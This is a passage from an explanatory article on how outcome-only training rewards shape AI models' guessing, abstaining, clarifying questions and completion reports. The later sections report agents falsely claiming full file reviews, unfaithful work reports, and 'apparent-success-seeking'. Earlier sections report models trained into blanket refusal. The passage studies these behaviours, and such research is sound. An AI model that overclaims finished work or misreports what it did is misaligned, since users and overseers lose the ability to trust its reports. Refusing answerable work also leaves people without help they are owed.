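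The researchers then tested the models on three sets of questions that have no answer. UMWP contains 600 mathematical word problems, SelfAware contains 1,032 factual questions such as where all aliens live, and SUM contains 246 altered competition problems. In one altered problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. The altered version omits the original condition that the list starts with 1, so many lists fit. A model with the standard training assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37, which is the same kind of silent guess as picking CSV for the export.

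Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the UMWP problems before training and 8% afterwards. Refusal rates fell for all four models on all three sets, and nine of the twelve rates after training were 2% or lower.

Outcome training clearly reduced refusals here, but even before it, none of the models refused more than about 20% of the questions, averaged over the three sets. On UMWP, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed to refuse 70% of the time before outcome training and 92% after it, so most of the problem came from earlier training. The 70% may include some responses that objected in other words, because Song and colleagues counted a refusal only if the final answer was the exact phrase "I don't know".

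In *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, Li and Ng (2025) also found that reinforcement learning for reasoning significantly increases hallucination. They attribute this to training dynamics, such as noisy updates and runs that settle on a poor strategy, whereas in the exam argument the cause is the reward for guessing. If training dynamics were the whole explanation, changing the reward for admitting ignorance should make little difference. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning for reasoning also amplifies hallucinations involving tools, and that reducing them through prompts or preference training consistently made the models less useful.

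### Training on problems that have no answer

Song and colleagues repeated the training after replacing 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones, which OpenAI's o3-mini had created by altering ordinary problems. On these, "I don't know" earned a reward of 1 and any other answer earned 0. In each cell below, the first figure is for standard training and the second is for training with the 10% mixture.

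| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMWP, refused | 1% → 81% | 8% → 85% | 0% → 79% | 0% → 4% |
| SelfAware, refused | 1% → 94% | 9% → 99% | 1% → 70% | 16% → 35% |
| SUM, refused | 1% → 73% | 2% → 90% | 0% → 75% | 0% → 1% |
| GSM8K (school problems), solved | 90% → 88% | 90% → 85% | 83% → 79% | 80% → 80% |
| MATH-500, solved | 70% → 70% | 72% → 72% | 43% → 40% | 70% → 70% |
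| AMC 2023 (40 competition problems), solved | 55% → 47% | 57% → 50% | 15% → 12% | 57% → 47% |

The reward in the second run was still binary and based only on the final answer, but the tasks now included some where admitting ignorance earned more than any answer could. So a binary, outcome-only reward teaches a model to hide its ignorance when every training problem has an answer, because saying "I don't know" then never earns the reward. The reward doesn't have this effect by itself.

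We can calculate when refusing should earn more than answering in the mixed training. Let *u* be the chance that a problem has no answer, and *p* the chance that the model solves an answerable problem. Refusing earns *u* on average, and answering earns (1 − *u*) × *p*. A model that couldn't tell the two kinds of problem apart would have to use the overall share of unanswerable problems as *u*. If that share were 10%, answering would earn more whenever *p* was above 11%. At 30%, the threshold would be 43%, and at 50%, refusing everything would earn at least as much as answering.

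When half the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B refused about 95% of the unanswerable test questions, but its average accuracy on solvable ones fell from about 55% to 45%. If it couldn't tell the two kinds apart, the reward would have pushed it to stop answering altogether, so it must have learned to recognise many of the problems with missing information.

The evidence supports that conclusion only for mathematics. All the solvable test questions were mathematical, so the tests didn't show whether the models still answered ordinary factual questions. A 99% refusal rate on SelfAware could mean that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recognises unanswerable questions, as Song and colleagues believe, or that it has started refusing factual questions in general.

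The 1.5-billion-parameter model barely changed when 10% of its training problems were unanswerable, but at 30% it refused about 90% of the unanswerable questions. This is probably because it had three times as many chances to try "I don't know" and be rewarded.

The larger models lost some accuracy as they became more cautious. Most of their losses on solvable problems were five points or less, but two of the three lost seven or eight points on the 40 competition problems. Bad labels may explain part of the loss. When two of the researchers reviewed a sample of o3-mini's alterations, they judged about 87% to be valid, so the training sometimes penalised a correct answer. For a coding task, a developer would have the same difficulty deciding whether information is really missing from the instruction or the agent could have found it in the repository.

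### Paying for "I don't know"

A developer can instead keep the ordinary tasks and change the reward for admitting ignorance. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, on requests from real chat logs. Their reward, Binary RAR, is 1 if nothing in the response contradicts documents retrieved from the web, and 0 otherwise. A right answer and an "I don't know" therefore both get 1, and a wrong answer gets 0.

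On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the model had abstained on only about 8% of questions, even though the prompt invited it to. After training it abstained on 55%:

| PopQA result | Before | After Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 71% | 27% |
| Right answers | 20% | 18% |
| Accuracy on the questions it chose to answer | 22% | 40% |
| Accuracy when the prompt required an answer | 20.2% | 20.6% |

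If the model had declined the same number of extra questions at random, its share of right answers would have fallen by about 10 points, but it fell by only about 2. The last row shows that the model hadn't forgotten anything. When Chen and colleagues trained the same model with the same algorithm but used a language-model judge's rating of overall quality as the reward, it still gave wrong answers to 69% of the questions. Only the reward differed between the two runs, so reinforcement learning itself can't be what makes a model guess.

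Under Binary RAR, a model that says "I don't know" to everything gets a perfect score, while an answer earns, on average, only its chance of being right, so the payoffs alone don't explain why the model kept answering. The researchers credit the anchor penalty, which preserved answers that the original model was already likely to give. When they weakened it, the model learned to write very short, uninformative replies. They also stopped training if the model lost more than 10% on any of their general benchmarks. Together these measures seem to have kept the model from refusing every question.

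In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for abstaining. They trained two small models with GRPO on medical exam questions with four options, and added "I don't know" as a fifth. The reward was 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, and an amount *r* for "I don't know", which they set between −0.5 and 0.3. If an answer is right with probability *p*, the average reward for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, so answering beats abstaining when *p* is above (1 + *r*)/2.

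| Reward for "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Granite 2B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen3 4B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

When the reward for abstaining, *r*, was −0.5, neither model abstained, which makes sense because a blind guess among four options also earns −0.5 on average. Both models abstained more as *r* rose, though by very different amounts. Granite appears to have abstained too much. With *r* at 0, it answered 21 of every 100 questions and got 15 of those 21 right. That 71% accuracy is above the 65% needed for answering to earn more than abstaining at *r* = 0.3, so by refusing every question in the last run, it gave up reward it could have earned. The test set had only about 100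 questions, so gaps of a few points between rows mean little.

The same method failed on open-ended mathematics problems. Before training, Granite said "I don't know" to 0.03% of them. With *r* at −0.25, abstaining had a higher expected reward than answering whenever the model's chance of being right was below 37.5%. Yet after training it never abstained. It solved 66% of the problems, up from about 50%, and got the rest wrong. Jha and colleagues attribute this to insufficient exploration. In another run, they first fine-tuned the model on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know", then trained it with *r* at −0.5. That model abstained on 39% of the problems but solved only 35%.

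This looks like the small model's failure in the hallucination-tax study. Training the model on examples of abstaining avoided the problem, but the model then answered far fewer questions correctly.

Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, avoid the exploration problem by not changing the model. They prove that with a binary reward, a model gains by stopping as soon as its chance of success falls below the reward for abstaining. The standard reward for abstaining is 0, and no chance falls below that, so the rule never stops the model. To apply the rule with a positive reward, they trained a small component to estimate the chance of success from the model's internal state while it reasons. Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, solved 16% of a set of olympiad problems. When the system used these estimates to withhold 90% of its answers, 64% of the remaining answers were right,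 compared with 34% for simpler methods. The model's internal state could therefore help predict failures that its answers didn't reveal.

In that analysis, a model that abstains hands the problem to a person or a stronger model, and the reward for abstaining represents how useful that help would be. Abstaining is therefore closer to escalation than to a plain "I don't know". Most training sets this reward to 0, which amounts to assuming that the help is worthless.

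### How often current models guess

The models in these four experiments have at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading laboratories' models. Measurements of those larger models before and after outcome training are hard to find, because laboratories mostly report comparisons between finished models. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave it a hallucination rate of 2%, against 9.4% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, and that an earlier version of the post gave 4.2% and 12.2%. On either pair of figures, the newer model seems to make fewer false statements, but we can't tell from them which part of its training was responsible.

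Artificial Analysis measures guessing in the same way for every developer's models. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model doesn't get right, including those it answers partially or not at all. The latest figures for two OpenAI models come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the figure for Claude Opus 5.5 comes from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

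| Model | Reasoning effort | Date | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | November 2026 | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | November 2026 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | October 2026 | 4% |

A low rate isn't an achievement if the model knows very little. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed a model with one billion parameters as the best on this measure, at 1%. Gemini 4 Carbon has a low rate but also answers many questions correctly. Its rate of 11% and its overall benchmark score of 54 (right answers minus wrong ones) imply that it gets about 59% of all questions right and 5% wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48, which implies about 65% right and 17% wrong, so it knows somewhat more than Carbon but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers.

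The rates also change quickly from one generation to the next. GPT-5.6 Sol guessed on 92% of the questions it couldn't get right and GPT-6 Astra on 51%, while accuracy rose by four points, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Google's Gemini 3 Pro guessed on 88%, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*. Artificial Analysis revised its questions in October 2026, so that figure isn't exactly comparable with Argon's 4%, but the revision is unlikely to explain the 84-point gap.

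All of these are reasoning models, and their developers have very probably trained them heavily on checkable outcomes. If such training made guessing unavoidable, no capable model would have a rate of 4%. The spread otherwise gives little reason to prefer one explanation over another, because the developers haven't published how they assigned rewards. Google may have rewarded admissions of ignorance, mixed unanswerable questions into the training, or taught abstention by example. The low rate might also come from a late stage of preference training. The 59% rate doesn't show that OpenAI's rewards favour guessing either, since a model can pick up the habit in pretraining and never lose it.

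Public benchmarks have also started to give developers a reason to discourage guessing. When it launched AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis (2025) made the same argument as Kalai and colleagues about grading without a penalty for errors. In the index that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in October, accuracy on this benchmark counts for 10% and avoiding hallucination for 5%. Suppose a model gets 60% of the questions right and never guesses. If the second component is one minus the hallucination rate, one more guess would raise the model's index score only if it had a better than 56% chance of being right, whereas any chance would be enough if only accuracy counted. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's gains on the previous version of the index partly to fewer hallucinations. That fits the view that developers respond to how leaderboards score guesses,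 although it isn't evidence that Google trained for this leaderboard.

### From abstaining to asking

AA-Omniscience is weak evidence about whether a model will ask clarifying questions. When the model doesn't know a fact being tested, a user who asks about it presumably doesn't either, so asking the user would be pointless. A model could decline every question it can't answer and still pick CSV for the export without asking which format the user wants.

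The altered mathematics problems are much closer to an underspecified task, because the person who set the problem could supply the missing fact. A model that refuses the blackboard problem has noticed a gap and not filled it with an assumption, which an agent must also do before it can ask about the export format. So the hallucination-tax study is good evidence that outcome training can weaken this first step, and that a different mix of tasks can restore it. The study did not reward or test the second step, which is to tell the user what is missing and continue after the reply. Its checker accepts only the words "I don't know", so a model gets no credit for adding that it needs to know where the list starts.

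Rewarding refusals might discourage questions. If "I don't know" earns a reward of 1 on every incomplete task in training, a model may learn to end the attempt whenever something is missing, even when a user is there to answer. An agent trained this way would decline to build the export, which for most users is worse than a CSV file they can ask it to change. Artificial Analysis similarly considers coding attempts useful even when they might not work, but does not consider made-up facts useful. A coding agent should therefore probably abstain less often than a model that answers factual questions, and how often it should ask depends on what a reply would add.

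At least one model improved on both behaviours. GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was 41 points below its predecessor's, and OpenAI describes the model as more likely to ask for clarification. A single change in training could have produced both improvements, or OpenAI could have worked on them separately.

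## Do coding agents ask when the specification is incomplete?

Refusing an unanswerable mathematics problem takes one decision, but a coding agent has to notice a gap in the middle of a long task, judge whether the code already settles the matter, and ask somebody if it doesn't. Several research groups have tested this by giving agents incomplete tasks and a way to ask questions. Most of the agents do ask, which suggests that outcome training hasn't taught them that questions never help. However, they often ask about the wrong things and miss many of the gaps that matter.

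### Tasks that guessing almost never solves

Trinh and colleagues built HiL-Bench from tasks that originally had complete instructions. Half of its 300 tasks are software changes, and in the other half the agent answers a question by writing a database query in SQL. Annotators removed or obscured information that the agent has to ask for, and the paper calls each gap a *blocker*. Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% are missing values, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. In one SQL task, the agent must count "quick pit stops" without being told how short a quick stop is.

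The agent can ask for help by calling the ask_human tool. A language model behind the tool compares the question with the list of blockers. If the question targets a blocker, the agent receives the missing information. Otherwise, it receives the reply "irrelevant question". The export format would probably not qualify as a blocker, because it has only three likely answers and Trinh and colleagues rejected gaps that a lucky guess could fill.

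Agents that can't ask almost never pass these tasks, but Trinh and colleagues required at least one model to pass nearly 90% of the time once it had all the missing information. Asking therefore greatly improves an agent's chance of passing, provided the question is specific enough to get a reply.

Two measures describe how well an agent asks. *Recall* is the share of a task's blockers that the agent's questions uncovered, and *precision* is the share of its questions that targeted a blocker. If a task has five blockers and an agent uncovers four of them with fifty questions, its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%. In the table, an agent passes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

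| Model and type of task | Passes with all information | Passes when it has to ask | Recall | Precision | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, SQL | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4, SQL | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SQL | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, SQL | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 1.5 |
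| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 4.7 |

Every model's pass rate fell by at least half. Part of the reason is strict scoring, since one unresolved blocker fails the task. But the GPT models also asked only one or two questions per task, and each task had about four gaps, so they could hardly have resolved them all.

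Trinh and colleagues suggest that models ask fewer good questions in software tasks because they know so many engineering conventions that they can always make a plausible guess, while databases depend more on local definitions. The results for Gemini and Claude fit this explanation, but the two GPT models uncovered a larger share of the blockers in the software tasks than in the SQL ones.

The models also differ a lot. On an extended leaderboard in the same paper, GPT-5.5 had a recall of 55% on software tasks, twice that of GPT-5.4, and a pass rate of 32%. MiniMax-M2.5, an open model, had a recall of 2% on the same tasks.

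### Noticing a gap and acting on it

An agent that carries on past a blocker may or may not have noticed it. To separate these cases, Trinh and colleagues had a language model classify more than 3,600 failed runs. At least three-quarters of the GPT models' reasoning failures on SQL tasks came from confidently applying a wrong belief, and having the ask_human tool barely changed this. An agent that is confident in its belief has no reason to ask. In one run, GPT-5.4 had to find badges for mentorship, but it dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge.

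Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, recognised that it was stuck and submitted anyway in 45% of its alignment failures, the category for runs in which the agent pursues the wrong goal or invents something. Sometimes it reasoned that the task was impossible and then handed in an empty result. Trinh and colleagues conclude that detecting uncertainty and resolving it are separate skills.

The 45% represents 9 of 20 runs on SQL tasks, all without the ask_human tool, so Claude had nobody to ask. With the tool, the figure was 8 of 20, compared with 12 of 34 for GPT-5.3-Codex, 11 of 35 for Gemini and 6 of 21 for GPT-5.4. These samples are too small to establish that Claude submits known failures more often than the others. Its high recall on SQL tasks is better evidence that it notices gaps, and it was the only model that said outright that a task was infeasible.

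*AgentAbstain*, the benchmark by Liu and colleagues that counts a final clarification request as an abstention, has a larger sample and covers general work with tools, such as booking travel and managing files. Its 263 tasks come in pairs that differ in one detail. In one version the agent should act, and in the other something makes acting wrong, such as a missing parameter or a failed safety check. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

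Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, getting 59.5% of the pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. On average, models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out and 59.1% of those they should have stopped. Opus 4.7 was the only model that was better at stopping (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%). In tasks where the problem appears only during the work, 74% of the failures to stop came after a tool's output had already shown the agent the warning sign, though the agent may not have understood what it implied.

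In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) removed information from SWE-bench Verified issues and tested agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A single agent that both coded and decided when to ask solved 61.2% of the issues, while a system with separate agents for finding missing information and coding solved 69.4%. According to the paper's abstract, the system with separate agents asked little on simple tasks and more on complex ones. Both used the same model, so the single agent probably failed to use an ability it had, although a system of several agents also gets more chances to work through the task.

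*CONTRA* (2026) also reports that agents left to decide for themselves often miss necessary questions, so its method searches broadly for possible questions and then filters them. With a limit of five questions on a set of programming problems, this method beat three others for all four agents tested, including one built on GPT-5.5. It also found more of the necessary questions than Claude Code did when both used the same language model.

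### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues then trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, to ask better questions. They ran separate training for SQL and software, each with 120 training tasks and 30 test tasks. A question that targeted a blocker earned 0.3, and an irrelevant or repeated one lost 0.1. At the end of the episode, the agent also earned a reward equal to the fraction of blockers it had found. In a task with four blockers, four questions that each target a different blocker earn 4 × 0.3 + 1 = 2.2. Adding six irrelevant or repeated questions lowers this to 1.6, and never asking earns 0.

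The reward gives no credit for passing the tests. It also encourages speculative questions. In the four-blocker task, a question that hits a new blocker earns 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 and a miss loses 0.1, so asking raises the expected reward whenever the chance of a hit is above about 15%.

Recall, precision and the pass rate all rose on the test tasks in both domains, even though the reward ignored the pass rate. A model trained only on SQL tasks also improved on software tasks, and vice versa, though by less than a model trained in the same domain. Trinh and colleagues take this as evidence that the model learned a general skill of detecting uncertainty. Both domains also share the ask_human tool, so learning to use it and to ask narrow questions might carry over too.

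The experiment has no run that rewards only passing the tests. It therefore shows that developers can train a model to ask, but not that outcome-only rewards suppress asking. Such rewards might even encourage asking in this environment, because an agent that doesn't ask almost always fails.

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model that only writes clarifying questions. They avoided an outcome reward because a coding agent would have had to complete a run of up to 30 steps for each set of questions to see whether the tests passed. The result also wouldn't have shown which question helped. Instead, they averaged four scores: whether the issue already answered the questions, whether they were generic, whether a user could answer them, and how much the requested information usually matters for solving an issue.

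CLARITI was tested on 250 SWE-bench Verified issues with information removed. A simulated user used the full issue text to answer one round of questions, and then the same coding agent attempted each fix.

| Who writes the questions | Questions per issue | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the agent gets the complete issue | 0 | 41.6% |

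CLARITI solved only three more of the 250 issues than GPT-5, a difference too small to mean much. The more useful result is that it asked two fewer questions per issue. Reinforcement learning produced most of the benefit, because the model solved only 24.2% of issues after supervised fine-tuning on example questions.

### A client who answers before the work starts

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested newer models on 100 tasks from real jobs on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Each job had paid at least $4,000. The agent gets an incomplete request and some project files, and questions a simulated client until it decides it is ready. It then builds the software without further contact, and succeeds only if the software passes every acceptance test.

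GPT-6 Astra passed 67% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 60%. The weakest of the nine models passed 39%. For two of the cheaper models, Li and colleagues also varied access to the client:

| Model | No client | Can ask while coding | Asks before coding | Has all requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 26% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 13% | 39% | 71% |

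Luna gained 43 points by asking before coding, which would outweigh the penalty for eight questions at the 0.05 each used in the export example. The agents faced no such penalty and could ask as many questions as they liked. Yet when they chose to stop asking, the client had fully disclosed on average only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model.

The prompt tells the agent to question the client about anything critical, so reluctance to ask can't be the whole explanation. The prompt also tells the agent not to open with a generic questionnaire, which may have kept some conversations short. And agents can infer some requirements from the project files, so the client doesn't need to spell out everything. But the two models that Li and colleagues tested with complete requirements did much better with them, so those models had stopped asking too early.

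The results for asking while coding seem to conflict with HiL-Bench, where asking everything at the start fails. Claude Opus 4.6 uncovered only 11% of the SQL blockers when it could ask questions but not inspect the database, and 61% when it could do both. The difference is that agents in *SWE-Clar* can read the project files before they ask. Li and colleagues suspect that agents that ask while coding mix up their old assumptions with the client's new answers.

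### Asking too much

Asking more questions doesn't always help. In HiL-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per SQL task, and nearly two-thirds failed to obtain missing information. Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.7 per software task, and almost three-quarters failed. These figures probably overstate the problem, because the benchmark's question-answering tool rejects broad questions that a helpful colleague would answer at least in part.

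Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that the agent's success levelled off as the number of questions grew, while the share that users could answer fell. When they trained CLARITI without the score for answerable questions, the agent solved 24.4% of issues, barely more than with no questions. They think unanswerable questions fill the agent's context with useless text. The full version of CLARITI sometimes asked nothing, as on one issue where GPT-5 asked only questions the user couldn't answer.

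A good agent also shouldn't ask about things it can find out for itself. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, studied 100 real sessions between users and coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out necessary requirements, but 52% of the useful requirements that users added later could have been inferred from the project.

One study used 64 tasks in which the simulated user doesn't know some of the requirements, but the agent can discover all of them from the code, the records or its own experiments. Eight leading models passed between 61% and 83% of the tasks when the instruction was complete. With the partial instruction, their pass rates on first submission were 53 to 67 percentage points lower, even though they had a tool for questioning the user. In 21 of 100 failed runs that the researchers audited, a check the agent ran had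 printed the violation, but the agent never fixed it. Asking more often wouldn't have helped much, since the user often didn't know the answer either.

### How often agents ask in real use

Benchmarks test agents in unusual situations, whereas Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions with real users. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to Cosmic, a software company that summarised the study, Claude asked in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, while people interrupted it in 7.1%.

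Anthropic also had Claude classify why it stopped:

| Reason | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

The list doesn't show whether Claude stopped at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may have been unnecessary, and that product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before it starts, may have affected the rate. The data also cover only one company's product, and Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous.

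### Do these agents behave as if they had learned never to ask?

Field data on Claude and the differences between models contradict the strongest version of the reward account, in which agents trained on test results stop asking altogether. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google very probably all train coding agents on test results, yet their models' recall on the HiL-Bench software tasks ranges from under a quarter to more than half. In *AgentAbstain*, newer Claude and Gemini models were 13 and 22 points better at stopping than their predecessors, while the GPT-5 series and DeepSeek's models became better at acting and worse at stopping.

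A weaker version of the claim could still be right. Outcome training may make agents less likely to ask while other training makes them more likely to, so a finished product's rate of asking depends on both. On this view, Claude Code asks often because Anthropic trains it to, and GPT-5.3-Codex asks rarely because nothing offset its training on tests. But this version fits any rate of asking, so confirming it would take a before-and-after test on a coding model, like the one Song and colleagues ran in mathematics.

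A reward that gives no credit for asking might make questions rare, but it doesn't explain why three out of four of Claude Opus 4.6's questions on software tasks failed to address the missing information, or why agents told to question a client stopped with about half of the requirements undisclosed. Weak judgement about what is missing explains both more directly. Training without users could contribute to that weakness, since an agent that never gets a reply can't learn which questions are useful.

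The reward account better explains how agents respond to stakes. Under a binary reward, changing the wrong server scores the same 0 as formatting a file wrongly, so training gives an agent no reason to be more careful when a mistake would do more damage. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five configurations of Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode on 69 families of tasks in DevOps (deploying and running software). When an instruction left the target unclear, agents often acted on the wrong one, and signs that a mistake would cause widespread damage had only a weak effect on their behavior. Liu and colleagues similarly found in *AgentAbstain* that models correctly held back on 58.5% of the tasks that would change something and 61.8% of those that only asked for information. Outcome-only training would produce this behavior, but a model would also behave this way if no stage of its training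 had taught it to weigh damage.

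## Do outcome rewards teach agents to persist and to claim completion?

An agent that silently picks CSV at least builds an export. The argument about outcome-only rewards also predicts two worse habits: pressing on when something blocks the task, and reporting work the agent never did. As with guessing, the incentive arises because an honest stop earns 0. But pressing on can earn more than 0 only if further work, legitimate or not, can still produce a pass, and a false report can do so only if the grader accepts it.

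### When a false report scores as well as finished work

In an invented example, an agent has to review 60 files and has read 40. A language model grades the final report. It accepts 80% of reports in which the agent claims a complete review and 30% of those in which the agent admits the review is incomplete. If the agent reads the last 20 files, it has a 5% chance of running out of time and scoring 0.

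| What the agent does | Expected reward if the grader sees only the report | Expected reward if the grader also checks which files the agent opened |
|---|---|---|
| Stops and claims a complete review | 0.80 | 0 |
| Stops and admits that it skipped 20 files | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Reads the other 20 files, then reports | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The false claim earns the most from the first grader, but finishing the work earns the most from the second. Both graders give one score at the end of the episode, so a single final score doesn't by itself reward overclaiming. The difference comes from the evidence each grader sees.

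A model could also learn to overclaim from a grader that never accepts a false report. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* that if training tasks are easy enough for the agent to finish every time, finishing the work and reporting it as finished always go together. A model that learned to do the work then earns the same reward as one that learned to report it as finished. The two would behave differently only when a user gives them a long, tedious task. Smyth and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, and distinguish it from specification gaming, where the grader accepts false reports. Giving the grader better evidence would fix specification gaming, while goal misgeneralisation calls for training tasks that the agent sometimes fails to finish.

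Pass/fail scoring gives agents more incentive to falsely claim completion on long tasks. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested 17 models on 46 tasks that can take hours, and awarded credit for each part completed. Only 6.4% of the runs earned at least 95% of the credit, while 62.8% made partial progress. A pass/fail reward would score those partial runs the same as the 30.8% that achieved almost nothing. An agent trained on such tasks with that reward would rarely earn anything by accurately reporting unfinished work.

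### How often agents overclaim

To measure the habit, Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review tasks such as auditing a billing service for security problems or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. All the files fit in each model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), so a lack of room can't explain a skipped file. The prompts did not pressure the agents to lie and asked them to describe how they had scoped the review. The researchers then compared each report with the record of the agent's tool calls. They generously counted a file as covered if the agent saw a single line unique to it.

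Twelve models produced 1,140 runs. In 67.9% of them, the agent left at least one file completely unread. Of these incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading, because the agent either claimed full coverage or didn't mention the gap. The models differed in which they did:

| Model | Runs that covered every file | Incomplete: admitted the gap | Incomplete: didn't mention it | Incomplete: claimed full coverage |
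|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| All twelve models | 32% | 20% | 28% | 53% |

Smyth and colleagues also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that covered every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 76.8%, so the false claim doesn't cause the misses, but it does remove the user's reason to look again.

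The rates probably overstate how often agents overclaim in ordinary work. The researchers deliberately made the tasks demanding because simpler collections of files didn't reliably elicit the behaviour. Telling agents to delegate to subagents (further copies of a model that each do part of the job) increased coverage, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete, depending on the model, were still misleading.

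In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from recorded sessions between developers and coding agents against what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports. They also analysed a separate set of 339 claims that agents had retracted after a user objected, and 69.3% of these overstated what the work had achieved. One agent reported "Done" after merging some changes and passing 225 tests, but it had pushed the result to the wrong repository.

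That 69.3% partly reflects how the researchers found the claims, since users are likely to notice and object to a fix that doesn't work. Some other errors in the set seem to be plain mistakes that a model would make whether or not it was rewarded for looking successful. For example, one agent created four to-do items and said there were 14 in total, when there were ten.

Developers report the problem too. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 (the safety document published with a model) lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding traffic. Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for false completion claims. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports more cheating on its hardest agent tasks and describes agents that fabricated accomplishments. This is consistent with either route to overclaiming,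 because harder tasks take more effort to finish, while claiming to have finished still takes little.

These measurements show that finished products overclaim, but they don't show why, because none of them compares a model before and after outcome training. Smyth and colleagues ran no training experiment. Yang and colleagues hypothesise that rewards favour completion over honest reporting, and say future training experiments should test this.

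### Stopping early and overselling

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argues for the reward explanation in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post that draws mostly on his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large, loosely specified tasks, Opus 4.5 regularly skipped parts of the work and then said it had finished. When he asked whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically said at once that it hadn't. So the model could tell that the work was incomplete but claimed to have finished anyway, just as models that can recognise an ambiguous question often still answer it.

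Greenblatt calls the tendency apparent-success-seeking. He expects it comes mainly from the way training grades tasks that are hard to check, and he thinks a jumble of learned habits drives it rather than a deliberate plan to deceive. The behaviour would also fit a model that is trying as hard as it can to do whatever would have scored well in training. His observations can't distinguish between these explanations, and he says that in many cases it's unclear whether the cause is bad incentives or a lack of skill.

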